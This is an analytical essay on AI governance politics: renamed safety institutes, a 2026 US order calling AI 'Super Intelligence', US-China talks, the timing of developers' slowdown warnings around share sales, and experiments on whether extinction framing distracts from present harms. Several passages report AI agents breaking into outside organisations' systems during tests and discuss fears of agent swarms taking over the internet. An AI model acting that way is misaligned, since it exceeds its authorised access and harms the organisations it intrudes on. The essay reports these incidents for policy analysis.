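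Kraus doesn't think Trump's election explains the whole shift. France had proposed bringing general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act, but by late 2023 it was arguing, with Germany and Italy, that the models' developers should regulate themselves. In the meantime, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. Its co-founder Cédric O, a former digital minister, had belonged to President Macron's party from the beginning. He warned that the costs of the Act "could kill Mistral". France was therefore protecting its own developer when it chose a theme for the Paris summit, although Macron had also supported start-ups for years.

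The Group of Seven rich democracies moved in the same direction. Kraus found that the word "safety" doesn't appear in their 2025 statement on AI. Apart from strain on power grids, the main danger they mentioned was being left out of the technological revolution.

Yet some of the work that began at Bletchley continued. In November 2023 a British minister told Parliament that Yoshua Bengio would lead a scientific report on the dangers of frontier AI. Bengio and colleagues published the 2026 edition in the same month as the New Delhi summit, and it covers the emerging risks that the declaration left out.

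### Two institutes change their names

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023. A minister told Parliament that its job was to build the state's own capacity to test AI and research its safety. In February 2025, just after the Paris summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said the new name reflected its focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and that its work would not change.

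That was nearly true. The institute announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and Kraus points out that in 2023 it had promised to study bias and misinformation. It kept most of its other subjects, and in July 2025 it launched a fund for research on alignment, a problem that can arise without an attacker. The British change thus removed some present harms from the institute's work and kept the catastrophic ones, which most people would not guess from the loss of the word "safety".

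The American institute changed more. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He argued that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The institute's tasks still include testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but Kraus points to a new one, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

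The government was less explicit about what the centre lost. A month later, the White House recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the Commerce Department's widely used guide to managing AI risks, and the centre is part of that department.

This centre continued testing too. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and reported that they were less capable and less secure than American ones. The finding may be correct, and the evaluators needed the same skills as before. But the choice of subject fits the staff's new duty to promote American technology as well as examine it.

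The new task also complicates the centre's alliances. In 2024 the United States formed an international network of safety institutes that includes the European Union. American evaluators now share test methods with a partner whose regulations their own office has instructions to resist. Kraus found, however, that several institutes were still testing models together in August 2025.

An outsider can check whether a renamed office also changed its work by comparing what it tested in the year before the change with what it tested in the year after. By that standard, the British institute did much the same work but dropped some subjects, while the American one ran similar tests for a different purpose.

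### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" for the AI that exists now. The same day, he signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence with the heads of six technology companies. Researchers already used that word for a future AI that would outperform people at practically everything, the kind of system MIRI expects to escape human control.

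The order changed the technology's name but not what the name covers. According to the text reproduced in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the order keeps the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set. A spam filter meets that definition, so the American government now classes spam filters as Super Intelligence. This may be temporary. Yadav reports in *Trump officially renames Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* that the order gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a federal definition. The adviser must also consider whether it should replace the existing one.

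In the order, Trump justified the name by the technology's rapid progress and the "limitless opportunities" it creates. He has also repeatedly said that "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. Critics suspect the renaming is a publicity exercise for an unpopular product. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) cites a poll in which 79% of Americans thought AI safety more important than having frontier models, and 73% said they would oppose a data centre in their neighbourhood.

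Trump already disliked the old name before that poll. The Daily Beast's *Now Trump Wants to Rename Artificial Intelligence to This* quotes him at an AI event in July 2025: "I can't stand it. I don't even like the name". This is good evidence that his dislike is sincere. But he suggested "genius" as the replacement then, so his taste better explains why he dropped "artificial" than why he chose "super". It also doesn't explain why he waited fourteen months to issue an order.

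Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist quoted in The Week's *'Artificial' or 'super'?*, says developers have every interest in calling their product super, and that the word is "just marketing". But their reactions have varied, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Ο Τραμπ χαρακτηρίζει «εχθρούς» όσους επιμένουν στον όρο «τεχνητή νοημοσύνη»* (2026). Elon Musk announced that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, while OpenAI's chief executive ruled out a new company name and its president said "artificial intelligence" at the White House in front of Trump.

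The new name could help the companies most in legislation. Senator Bernie Sanders and a Texas Democrat have proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. Once that word officially means any AI, such a bill seems to ban even spam filters, and its supporters have to explain what they mean before they can argue for it. This could happen even if nobody planned it. The name could also backfire, because people who have heard that superintelligence might end humanity may worry when their government claims to have it already.

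Private companies don't have to obey the order, but its terms have spread within government. Newsbeast's *«Θα απαγορεύσουμε επίσημα τον όρο "Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη"»*, another Greek report, says PubMed, the government's database of medical research, told its users it was adopting the new terms. Newsbeast also quotes Jay Clayton, whom Trump has named as one of the leaders of a "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton uses the competition frame again, arguing that failing to be first increases the dangers, especially those from America's adversaries.

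### One dialogue with two names

Days before the order, Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would meet by November. Trump added that Xi seemed to like the name. Some press reports made a stronger claim, including Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, which said the two leaders had agreed to use the name.

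Beijing's statements don't support that. The foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Two days later its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, spoke of "the artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he also wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, which the American name doesn't suggest. China thus kept its own term without openly contradicting Trump.

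The planned subjects are much the same under either name. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, mentioned autonomous agents that nobody can control, and cyber and biological weapons in the hands of terrorists or other non-state groups. Experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought that one side would probably notify the other if an AI agent broke into its computer systems. The ministers at Seoul had very similar worries. The Trump administration dropped the word "safety" from its institute's name, but it has now put the most serious safety problems on the agenda with China under a grander name. It is unknown whether anything will come of it. One former American official told an audience that the summit's limited results may already be close to the most the two countries can manage.

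China had reacted more sharply earlier that month, when the heads of several American developers called for slower development. Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears* reports that Chinese officials dismissed the warnings as "fearmongering", and that the state-run *Global Times* described a slowdown as a way to "contain" China. But Xi has said that AI must always remain under human control, so Beijing evidently accepts that losing control would be dangerous, but objects to slowing development to prevent it.

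It has commercial reasons to object. At the time, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' AI, were Chinese and open-weight. Western safety rules that shut out such models would be costly for their developers. *Global Times* can also point out that Anthropic has called for both a slowdown and export controls that keep advanced chips from China.

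Trump said a slowdown would benefit China. Whether he or *Global Times* is right depends on who would have to slow down. If only the most advanced American developers did, their Chinese competitors could catch up. If everyone had to stop at the current level while America kept its advantage in chips, China would remain behind. Neither government has much reason to specify a version that would treat both countries equally, because a vague proposal is easier to blame on the other side.

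### Whether governments follow their voters

An innocent explanation for much of this is that governments stress the dangers their voters face. African governments are a good test because few have frontier developers to protect. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* examined 35 speeches and public statements, as well as 14 AI strategies from 13 countries and the African Union. All 14 strategies heavily emphasized economic development. The paper rated only Nigeria's and Morocco's high on safety, and six others low.

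When these governments did discuss dangers, they mostly focused on what the study calls proximate risks, such as disinformation, biased algorithms and cybercrime. These risks already harm people. During Kenya's 2022 elections, for example, altered audio clips helped inflame ethnic tensions. Existing regulators also know roughly how to deal with such risks. Structural risks, such as weakened democratic oversight or AI systems with goals of their own, received little attention.

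One defence of this emphasis is that AI safety is a luxury poor countries can attend to once they have electricity and hospitals. The researchers reply that many of the harms are already present, and that technology companies influence what governments regard as urgent. The first point is a good answer to the luxury argument, but it supports the innocent explanation, since the present harms are the ones these governments discuss. The second may be true, but the study doesn't trace any company's influence on the strategies.

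The ratings depend on how the researchers read a small set of documents, which can conflict. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high on safety while its leaders' speeches scored low, and its prime minister has said that he worries more about his country's slumber than about AI. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda joined the warnings about catastrophe at Bletchley but wrote mainly about more immediate dangers at home. A government's signature on a summit statement is therefore weak evidence of its priorities.

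In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a language model to pick out 5,317 that connected AI with work. Of the content that described AI as a threat, 53.1% concerned the loss of jobs and income, 19.5% control and surveillance at work, and 14.8% falling behind in the AI economy.

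The researchers left out speeches that had nothing to do with work, so the first figure doesn't show that legislators fear unemployment more than catastrophe. They also call this breakdown by topic exploratory. A better sign that politicians follow their voters is that work featured in 18.0% of speeches about AI in 2023 and in 33.8% by early 2026.

Other results fit the innocent explanation less well. Chueri and Törnberg found that parties in government were more likely than opposition parties to describe AI as an opportunity, even after allowing for party family, country and year. Governing and opposition politicians face the same labour market, so voters' problems alone can't explain the difference. Governments have to deliver growth, though, which might make them more hopeful about AI. The researchers also don't claim that taking office causes the difference.

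Earlier research found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties, yet these parties, much like mainstream conservatives, mostly describe AI's effect on work as an opportunity. Although job loss dominated the talk of threats, only 2.3% of the responses speakers proposed involved compensating workers, while 55.2% involved investing in AI or encouraging its use.

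The innocent explanation also doesn't fit the British institute well. Most British voters are more likely to encounter a biased hiring system than a biological weapon, yet bias is the issue the institute dropped. Ministers could reply that equality and data protection regulators already deal with bias, while hardly anyone in government outside the institute can test whether a model would help a terrorist. That division of labour would be sensible, provided the regulators have the staff and access to models they need.

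## When issues are raised and when they are put off

A minister may leave bias to other regulators this year but take it up after an election, and a developer that asked for speed may ask for caution a few months later. The timing matters because a legislature that doesn't address an issue may not return to it for years.

### Windows, and the events that open them

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), Kingdon argued that governments make big changes when three things coincide: officials see a problem, someone has a workable proposal ready, and the politics favour action, for example because of an election or a change in the public mood. He called such a moment a policy window. Windows tend to close quickly, so people who want a particular law prepare a proposal in advance and wait for a problem to attach it to.

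Suppose AI agents break into a hospital's computers in July. Legislators stay interested for three months, but drafting a serious bill takes six. The only bills that can pass are those written before the attack, perhaps with a different danger in mind. An opponent of legislation could block it without winning the argument, by getting everyone to agree to a three-month review.

A window for action on an issue often opens because of what the political scientist Thomas Birkland called a focusing event. This is a sudden, fairly rare event that harms a recognisable place or group, or hints at greater harm to come, and that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. An oil spill is a good example, because nobody can choose when it happens and the oil company can't delay the news.

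AI incidents fit this definition less well, because the developer may be the only one who knows about them. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several from 2026. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a security test in May, but Google did not disclose this until 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. OpenAI had less choice about when to disclose its own incident, which it did on 21 July, because the victim, the AI start-up Hugging Face, had detected the intrusion a week earlier. A developer that finds such an incident in its own records can decide, within limits, when to make it public.

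### Four sequencing moves

A developer that expects a law can offer voluntary commitments before anyone drafts one. Officials tend to accept, because a promise takes weeks and a law may take years. The danger then looks less urgent, and opponents of a bill can ask legislators to wait and see whether the promises work. Nobody can fine the companies for breaking them. If legislators return to the subject, they will probably start from the text the companies wrote. But a company that wants a law might make the same offer, to show that the rules are workable. To tell these motives apart, it helps to check whether the promise comes with a date or condition for making it compulsory.

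AI companies may also ask for federal rules once state bills advance. They agree that AI needs regulation, but object to fifty different versions of it and ask Congress to act instead. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed a California safety bill a week before the state's legislature passed it, arguing that such rules should come from Washington. The governor vetoed the bill, and Congress passed nothing comparable. The argument isn't in itself a pretext, since a single national rule is easier to follow than fifty state ones. A company is asking for a better rule if it wants state laws to stand until a federal one replaces them, but removing the state laws first could leave no rule at all.

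An actor can also put off an issue by asking for more evidence. This is reasonable when the evidence is thin, and Amodei gives a sincere-sounding example in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks that slowing AI down in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares studying them for this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says he changed his mind because of AI's growing part in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. Someone who is only stalling will usually avoid saying what evidence would be enough, because they would be expected to act if it appeared.

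The hardest move to judge is a promise of restraint that depends on what rivals do. According to Daily Sabah, Anthropic divided its internal guidelines into two columns in February 2026. One lists what the company refuses to do regardless of its rivals, and the other lists what it thinks the whole industry should avoid but won't give up alone.

A little game theory shows why a sincere company might want the second column. Suppose a developer values the outcomes like this:

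- 4 if it and its rival both slow down
- 3 if it races while the rival slows down
- 2 if both race
- 0 if it slows down alone

If the rival keeps its word with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2. Slowing down is better only if p is above 2/3. So even though this developer prefers a joint slowdown to any other outcome, it will refuse to go first if it thinks its rival has a 50% chance of cheating.

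A developer that would rather everyone raced can bluff by making the same offer to slow down as a sincere developer. But the two should disagree about inspections. The sincere developer needs them before it can safely slow down, while the bluffer has reason to oppose them because they make its offer more likely to be accepted.

Amodei does well on this test. He says outside evaluators with employee-like access are the key to verifying any commitment on pace, and Anthropic agreed to admit them regardless of what its rivals did. But evaluators in Anthropic's offices mostly reassure OpenAI, while Anthropic's own p depends on evaluators at OpenAI and Google. The other two steps of Amodei's plan, coordination among democracies and then with China, depend entirely on other people.

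### From a letter to a pledge, twice

The 2023 episode began without a focusing event such as a disaster, although ChatGPT had attracted enormous attention since the previous November. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Musk signed the letter and registered his own AI company in the same month.

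On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that he would support a new agency to license the most capable models. Two weeks later he, Amodei and Hassabis signed the statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On 21 July, seven companies promised the Biden White House that they would test their models before release and share what they learned about risks.

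In four months, the main request weakened from a pause to a licence and then to a promise. Different people made these requests, so the change may not have been planned. But Congress never created the licensing agency. Biden followed up in October with an executive order that required some developers to report their test results. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, which he could not have done with a statute.

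The mood had turned by then. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei blamed this partly on people worried about AI risk. He thought that "some of the least sensible voices" had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, using quasi-religious language and demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, and that a backlash was bound to follow.

He made smaller requests that winter. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic thought legislation should start with transparency. By 10 June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he was comparing political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree so slow that he needs a full day to say hello.

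Early that June, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had filed preliminary papers for share offerings. Both were also talking about AI that could build its own successors, and about international coordination to slow it down. OpenAI had already been calling for a body like the UN's nuclear watchdog since 2023. That summer's disclosures about agents breaking into outside systems during tests came more than a month later.

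The disclosures came close together. OpenAI made its announcement about Hugging Face on 21 July. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta reported a similar case on 5 August. One company's disclosure may have prompted the others to check their own records, or it may have made disclosure less damaging for them, because a problem that several companies have admitted looks like the industry's rather than one company's.

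In September Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and his post spread widely. Tom's Hardware noted that he had released no internal documents and pointed to no particular harm. A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei published his essay. ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) describes his main fear, that in six to twelve months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet.

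Altman agreed that weekend. He wrote that pacing did not mean stopping, but that "it should be slower than it otherwise could be." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman also promised to admit independent evaluators, and that Musk said "Dario is right". Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis also expressed support.

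Others rejected these fears just as quickly. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, called them "made up". Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins". ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that he later dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" that would help China.

In Kingdon's terms, there was now a problem and a proposal, but the politics were missing. The problem was also less compelling than it might have been. Amodei conceded that the attack on Hugging Face had hurt nobody and done minimal economic damage, so he had to present it as a preview of something worse.

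On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House accord. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers of control: monitoring of models inside the company, a team to check the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. None of these limits the pace of development. Basu summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The external evaluators are a weaker version of Amodei's, without the employee-like access. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or single testing method.

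| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What drew attention | ChatGPT's success | Break-ins by AI agents, disclosed from 21 July |
| Call to slow down | Open letter, 22 March | Amodei's essay, 12 September |
| Heads of rival developers join | Extinction statement, 30 May | Altman, Musk and Hassabis, within days |
| Voluntary pledge at the White House | 21 July, seven companies | 29 September, six companies |
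| Days from call to pledge | 121 | 17 |
| President's position | Wanted some binding rules, and issued an order in October | Against regulation |

Real break-ins produced another pledge more quickly than a popular chatbot had, but they didn't produce stronger rules. Trump and Nvidia signed it within weeks of ridiculing the fears behind it, which suggests that it requires little of signatories who don't share those fears. In the wording that The Western Journal quotes, the signatories accept that legislators might one day make these steps compulsory, but they give no date or condition.

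Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told ABC News that she thought the September warnings had drawn attention away from other issues. These include mass surveillance, the environmental effects of data centres and the use of AI in war, where it already helps to kill people. The accord supports her view, since its controls concern cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack. She also lists uncontrolled hacking incidents, but this example is less convincing because Amodei's essay centred on one.

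### After the accord

In October the companies were busy with investors. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI was hurrying to secure commitments before Anthropic listed. Early that month, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. By November some were considering $1.1 trillion, after a company briefing on its finances and a sharp fall in technology shares. Any increase in Anthropic's price from the September warnings didn't last until the sale, though nobody can know what the estimates would have been without them.

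The politics changed on 3 November, when the Democrats won the midterm elections. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) suggests that AI arguably helped them, because many voters were sceptical of data centres. Anthropic went public on 19 November in the largest initial public offering on record.

Eleven days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asked for a federal law requiring risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also impose "speed limits" on AI that improves itself and hold back models that reach dangerous capabilities without matching safeguards. In January he had wanted to start with transparency. Climate researchers would recognise a policy that grows stricter over time, but a sceptic could reply that he asked for the stricter measures only when control of Congress was about to change.

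UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) quotes him saying he wanted a law because nothing else would "ensure widespread compliance". This doesn't fit the theory that Anthropic signed the accord to prevent legislation.

Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that the company plans to try a 14-day wait before using a new model to help build better ones, and that it wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is therefore volunteering for about a sixth to a quarter of the wait it thinks is right, and whether it waits longer depends on its rivals.

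Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, followed Amodei a few hours later with *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and requiring proof of adequate safeguards before developers pass each threshold. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower figure means better prediction.

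Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* lists what the proposal leaves open: where the first limit should be, who would check it, and what would happen to a developer that ignored it. The plan relies on agreement among the laboratories and gives governments no specific role. This is more like the first sequencing move, a voluntary scheme offered just before a new Congress might draft a compulsory one. But OpenAI had told reporters in September that the laboratories needed independent auditors if the government wouldn't regulate them, so it may simply have stopped expecting federal regulation.

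### What the dates can show

The timing of the AI companies' September warnings doesn't show whether self-interest or sincere concern prompted them. The warnings came just before the midterm elections and the companies' own share offerings, and ABC News reported suspicion about this timing on 27 September. But they also followed three disclosures of AI agents breaking into other people's systems, and a sincere executive would be expected to speak up after that.

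The same goes for Trump, who signed the accord ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure and five weeks before an election in which AI was unpopular.

Amodei also warns so often that a warning near the share sale is no great coincidence. He published essays on AI's dangers in late January, by 10 June, on 12 September and on 30 November. The longest gap was about 135 days, so whatever date Anthropic had chosen for its sale in that period, a critic could have found an essay within ten weeks of it. His public concern also predates Anthropic. Tom's Hardware says he called for global coordination on AI in 2019, when OpenAI released an early language model.

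The break-ins cannot fully explain why Amodei began asking for a slowdown, because Anthropic had floated a coordinated suspension in June, before the public knew about them and at about the time it filed for its offering. That date is the most awkward one for Anthropic's defenders. They can answer that the worry in June was self-improving AI, which Amodei still gives as the first of his two reasons, and that in September he added a commitment that didn't depend on rivals.

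Approaching share sales can't explain all the warnings, because leaders at two AI developers with no sale ahead also supported a slowdown. Musk's SpaceX, which now develops AI as well as rockets, had already raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and Google has been a listed company since 2004.

This is weak evidence, since Musk's support was three words long and Google invests in Anthropic. It also does not rule out other commercial motives. Alberto called the timing of the essay "impeccable", partly because Anthropic and OpenAI were so far ahead that America could slow down without losing its lead. A leading company may like a slowdown that keeps its competitors behind, whether or not it is about to sell shares. Huang rejected the warnings, and his company, Nvidia, was also publicly listed, but it earns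 its money from the growth that a slowdown would interrupt.

A better test is whether the warnings stopped once the money had arrived, and they didn't. The November essay asked for more than the September one had. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the delay. But a few weeks earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, largely with the help of AI.

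This is evidence against Marcus's claim in June that the warnings were only "pre-IPO marketing", but it is weaker than it seems, because the founders still had an interest in the share price after the sale. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the seven founders sold about 23 million shares at $83, for $1.9 billion. Their combined stake was worth nearly $150 billion, so they had sold little more than 1% of it. Investors also didn't mind the delay. The shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it, although a single day's rise can have many causes.

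Announcing the delay before 19 November would have been a stronger sign, because Anthropic would have risked a lower price for shares it still had to sell. Buyers did get one warning in advance, as Tangermann reports in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (2026). The prospectus's list of risks begins with the claim that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But lawyers put risks into a prospectus so that shareholders can't later sue over their absence, and they would probably have advised including this one whether or not the founders worried about it.

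OpenAI's share sale, perhaps in 2027, will provide another test. If Altman is still asking for limits on superintelligence a year after the sale, even while the share price is falling and with no recent incident to react to, the approaching sale will look like a poor explanation of what he said in 2026. Dated drafts would be better evidence than any of this. An outline of the September essay dated May would rule out the break-ins as its cause, and a banker's note about when to publish it would be strong evidence that a share sale influenced the timing.

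## What frames do to the public and to legislators

A developer that talked about extinction to draw legislators' attention away from discrimination would succeed only if worrying about one danger makes people worry less about another. Researchers have tested this with headlines, and have also tested how other frames affect the public and legislators.

### The distraction claim

In June 2023, soon after the statement on extinction, an editorial in *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper that disputes the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk are not constructive. That October, Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, argued that calling hypothetical harms more important than existing ones shifts money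 and legislative attention.

The researchers Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo raised a version of this worry in 2016, years before ChatGPT. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* suggested a mechanism: books about superhuman AI are full of vivid thought experiments, which make the subject easy to talk about whether or not it poses the greatest risk.

A company can also use the distraction claim to draw attention away from catastrophic risk, just as critics accuse other companies of drawing attention away from bias. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out more immediate problems. As an open-weight developer, Meta had a lot to lose from rules about catastrophic misuse, though that doesn't make Clegg wrong.

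*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the distraction claim as a formal argument with two premises: talk of existential risk has certain effects, such as more hype and investment, and anything with those effects distracts from present harms. The paper questions both premises. ChatGPT's success could have caused both the investment and the fear, in which case the fear didn't cause the investment. It isn't obvious that more money in AI means less attention to biased software, since a bigger industry also attracts more investigators. The paper allows that a warning could distract if it is very abstract, concerns only systems that don't exist yet and explicitly plays down present harms.

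The claim is causal, and it could be true of individuals, institutions, both or neither. The evidence about individuals is much better.

### Five headlines

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in writing quality.

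Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits in up to three ways: how capable AI is of causing them, how likely they are in the next ten years, and how significant their impact would be if they happened. The table shows how far the existential headlines moved these ratings compared with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values in brackets because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if all of them were false, three or four would pass the usual 5% test by chance.

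| Effect of the existential headlines on | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

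The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In June, Hoes and Gilardi also used a ten-point scale, on which the effect was not statistically significant after adjustment.

If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. Of the seven estimates for these harms, including one on a ten-point capability scale that the table leaves out, six are positive. Only the February estimate is statistically solid, and there, people who read about extinction thought AI slightly more capable of causing bias and job losses too. This makes sense if people take a warning about extinction mainly as news that AI is powerful.

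The exception is the drop of 0.42 in May, the only result that looks like distraction, which narrowly missed significance after adjustment. People who have just read about the end of humanity may think biased hiring software matters less by comparison, while still believing it is common. The effect did not appear in June, when the sample was larger. The simple average of the two results is a drop of about 0.16 on a ten-point scale, so even if part of the effect is real, it is small.

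The impact scale is also hard to interpret. Participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate harms. Human extinction would presumably be worse than any amount of misinformation, so either people rated nearly everything high or they weren't rating the size of the damage.

Hoes and Gilardi conclude that existential narratives don't systematically distract people from immediate harms. Participants in their experiments thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read. Hoes is more cautious in the University of Zurich's press release about the experiments, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones.

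That caution is right, because a rating scale doesn't force anyone to choose. A participant can rate extinction, bias and fraud all nine out of ten, but a legislature with time for only one AI bill has to choose among them. In Chong and Druckman's terms, a frame can lead people to give bias less weight without changing how bad they think it is, and separate ratings would not detect this. A better test would be to give people a fixed budget, say $100 million for AI regulators, and see whether those who had read about extinction spent less of it on discrimination.

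The exposure was also brief, and participants answered straight afterwards, whereas the critics are worried about years of news coverage. Someone who wanted to distract the public would probably describe a catastrophe and add that bias is trivial by comparison. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* considered this combination the most likely to work, but these experiments did not set out to test it.

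The published article also doesn't report whether the headlines about immediate harms made people less worried about extinction. People who fear extinction sometimes complain that attention to immediate harms has this effect.

### Bills, grants and searches

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to treat AI as human, says that Hoes and Gilardi's study of individuals counts against distraction in individual minds but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

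The evidence on institutions is older and much weaker. Around the end of 2023, an AI governance worker posted an analysis on an online forum, looking for signs of distraction after the risk of extinction from AI became news that spring. The analyst admitted to being closer to those who fear extinction than to the critics.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, which suggests that talk of extinction had not led Washington to neglect present harms. Between June and November, members of Congress from both parties also introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights, though introducing a bill is easy and is weak evidence of what a legislature will spend its time on.

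Grants to critics of present-day AI went up. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Its grants to DAIR, which represented critical scholars among the three camps, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. But foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the spring.

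The Google search data were harder to interpret. The analyst modelled how interest in existential risk related to interest in other topics, controlling for general interest in AI. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches about copyright fell by about 0.3 and searches about the Algorithmic Justice League rose by about 0.3. For most topics, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The analyst acknowledged that the model certainly left out some causes.

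These findings show that attention to harms such as bias didn't collapse after the extinction statement, but they don't show what would have happened without it. ChatGPT made every subject connected with AI more popular, so concern about extinction could have drawn money and searches away from bias even if bias attracted more of both than before. The analysis also covers only about eight months.

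The roundtables on risk at Bletchley are one piece of evidence on the other side. Three of the four dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one dealt with democracy, rights and fairness together. The British government said this was because other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and a prominent critic of AI hype, once made the distraction argument. In 2025 he welcomed Hoes and Gilardi's paper and said he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He separates the effect on individuals' opinions from the effect on the coalitions that influence policy, and thinks the fears about both have not come true. His view deserves some weight because he gave up an argument that would have helped his own side.

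The forum analyst came to think the dispute was beside the point, and on this point I mostly agree. People call attention a distraction when they think it is going to the wrong thing. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, a legislature that spends half of its AI time on extinction isn't distracted, even if it spends less on bias as a result. If the chance is one in a billion, even an hour spent on extinction is too much. Measuring whether attention moves can help us judge whether a distraction strategy could work, but not where attention should go.

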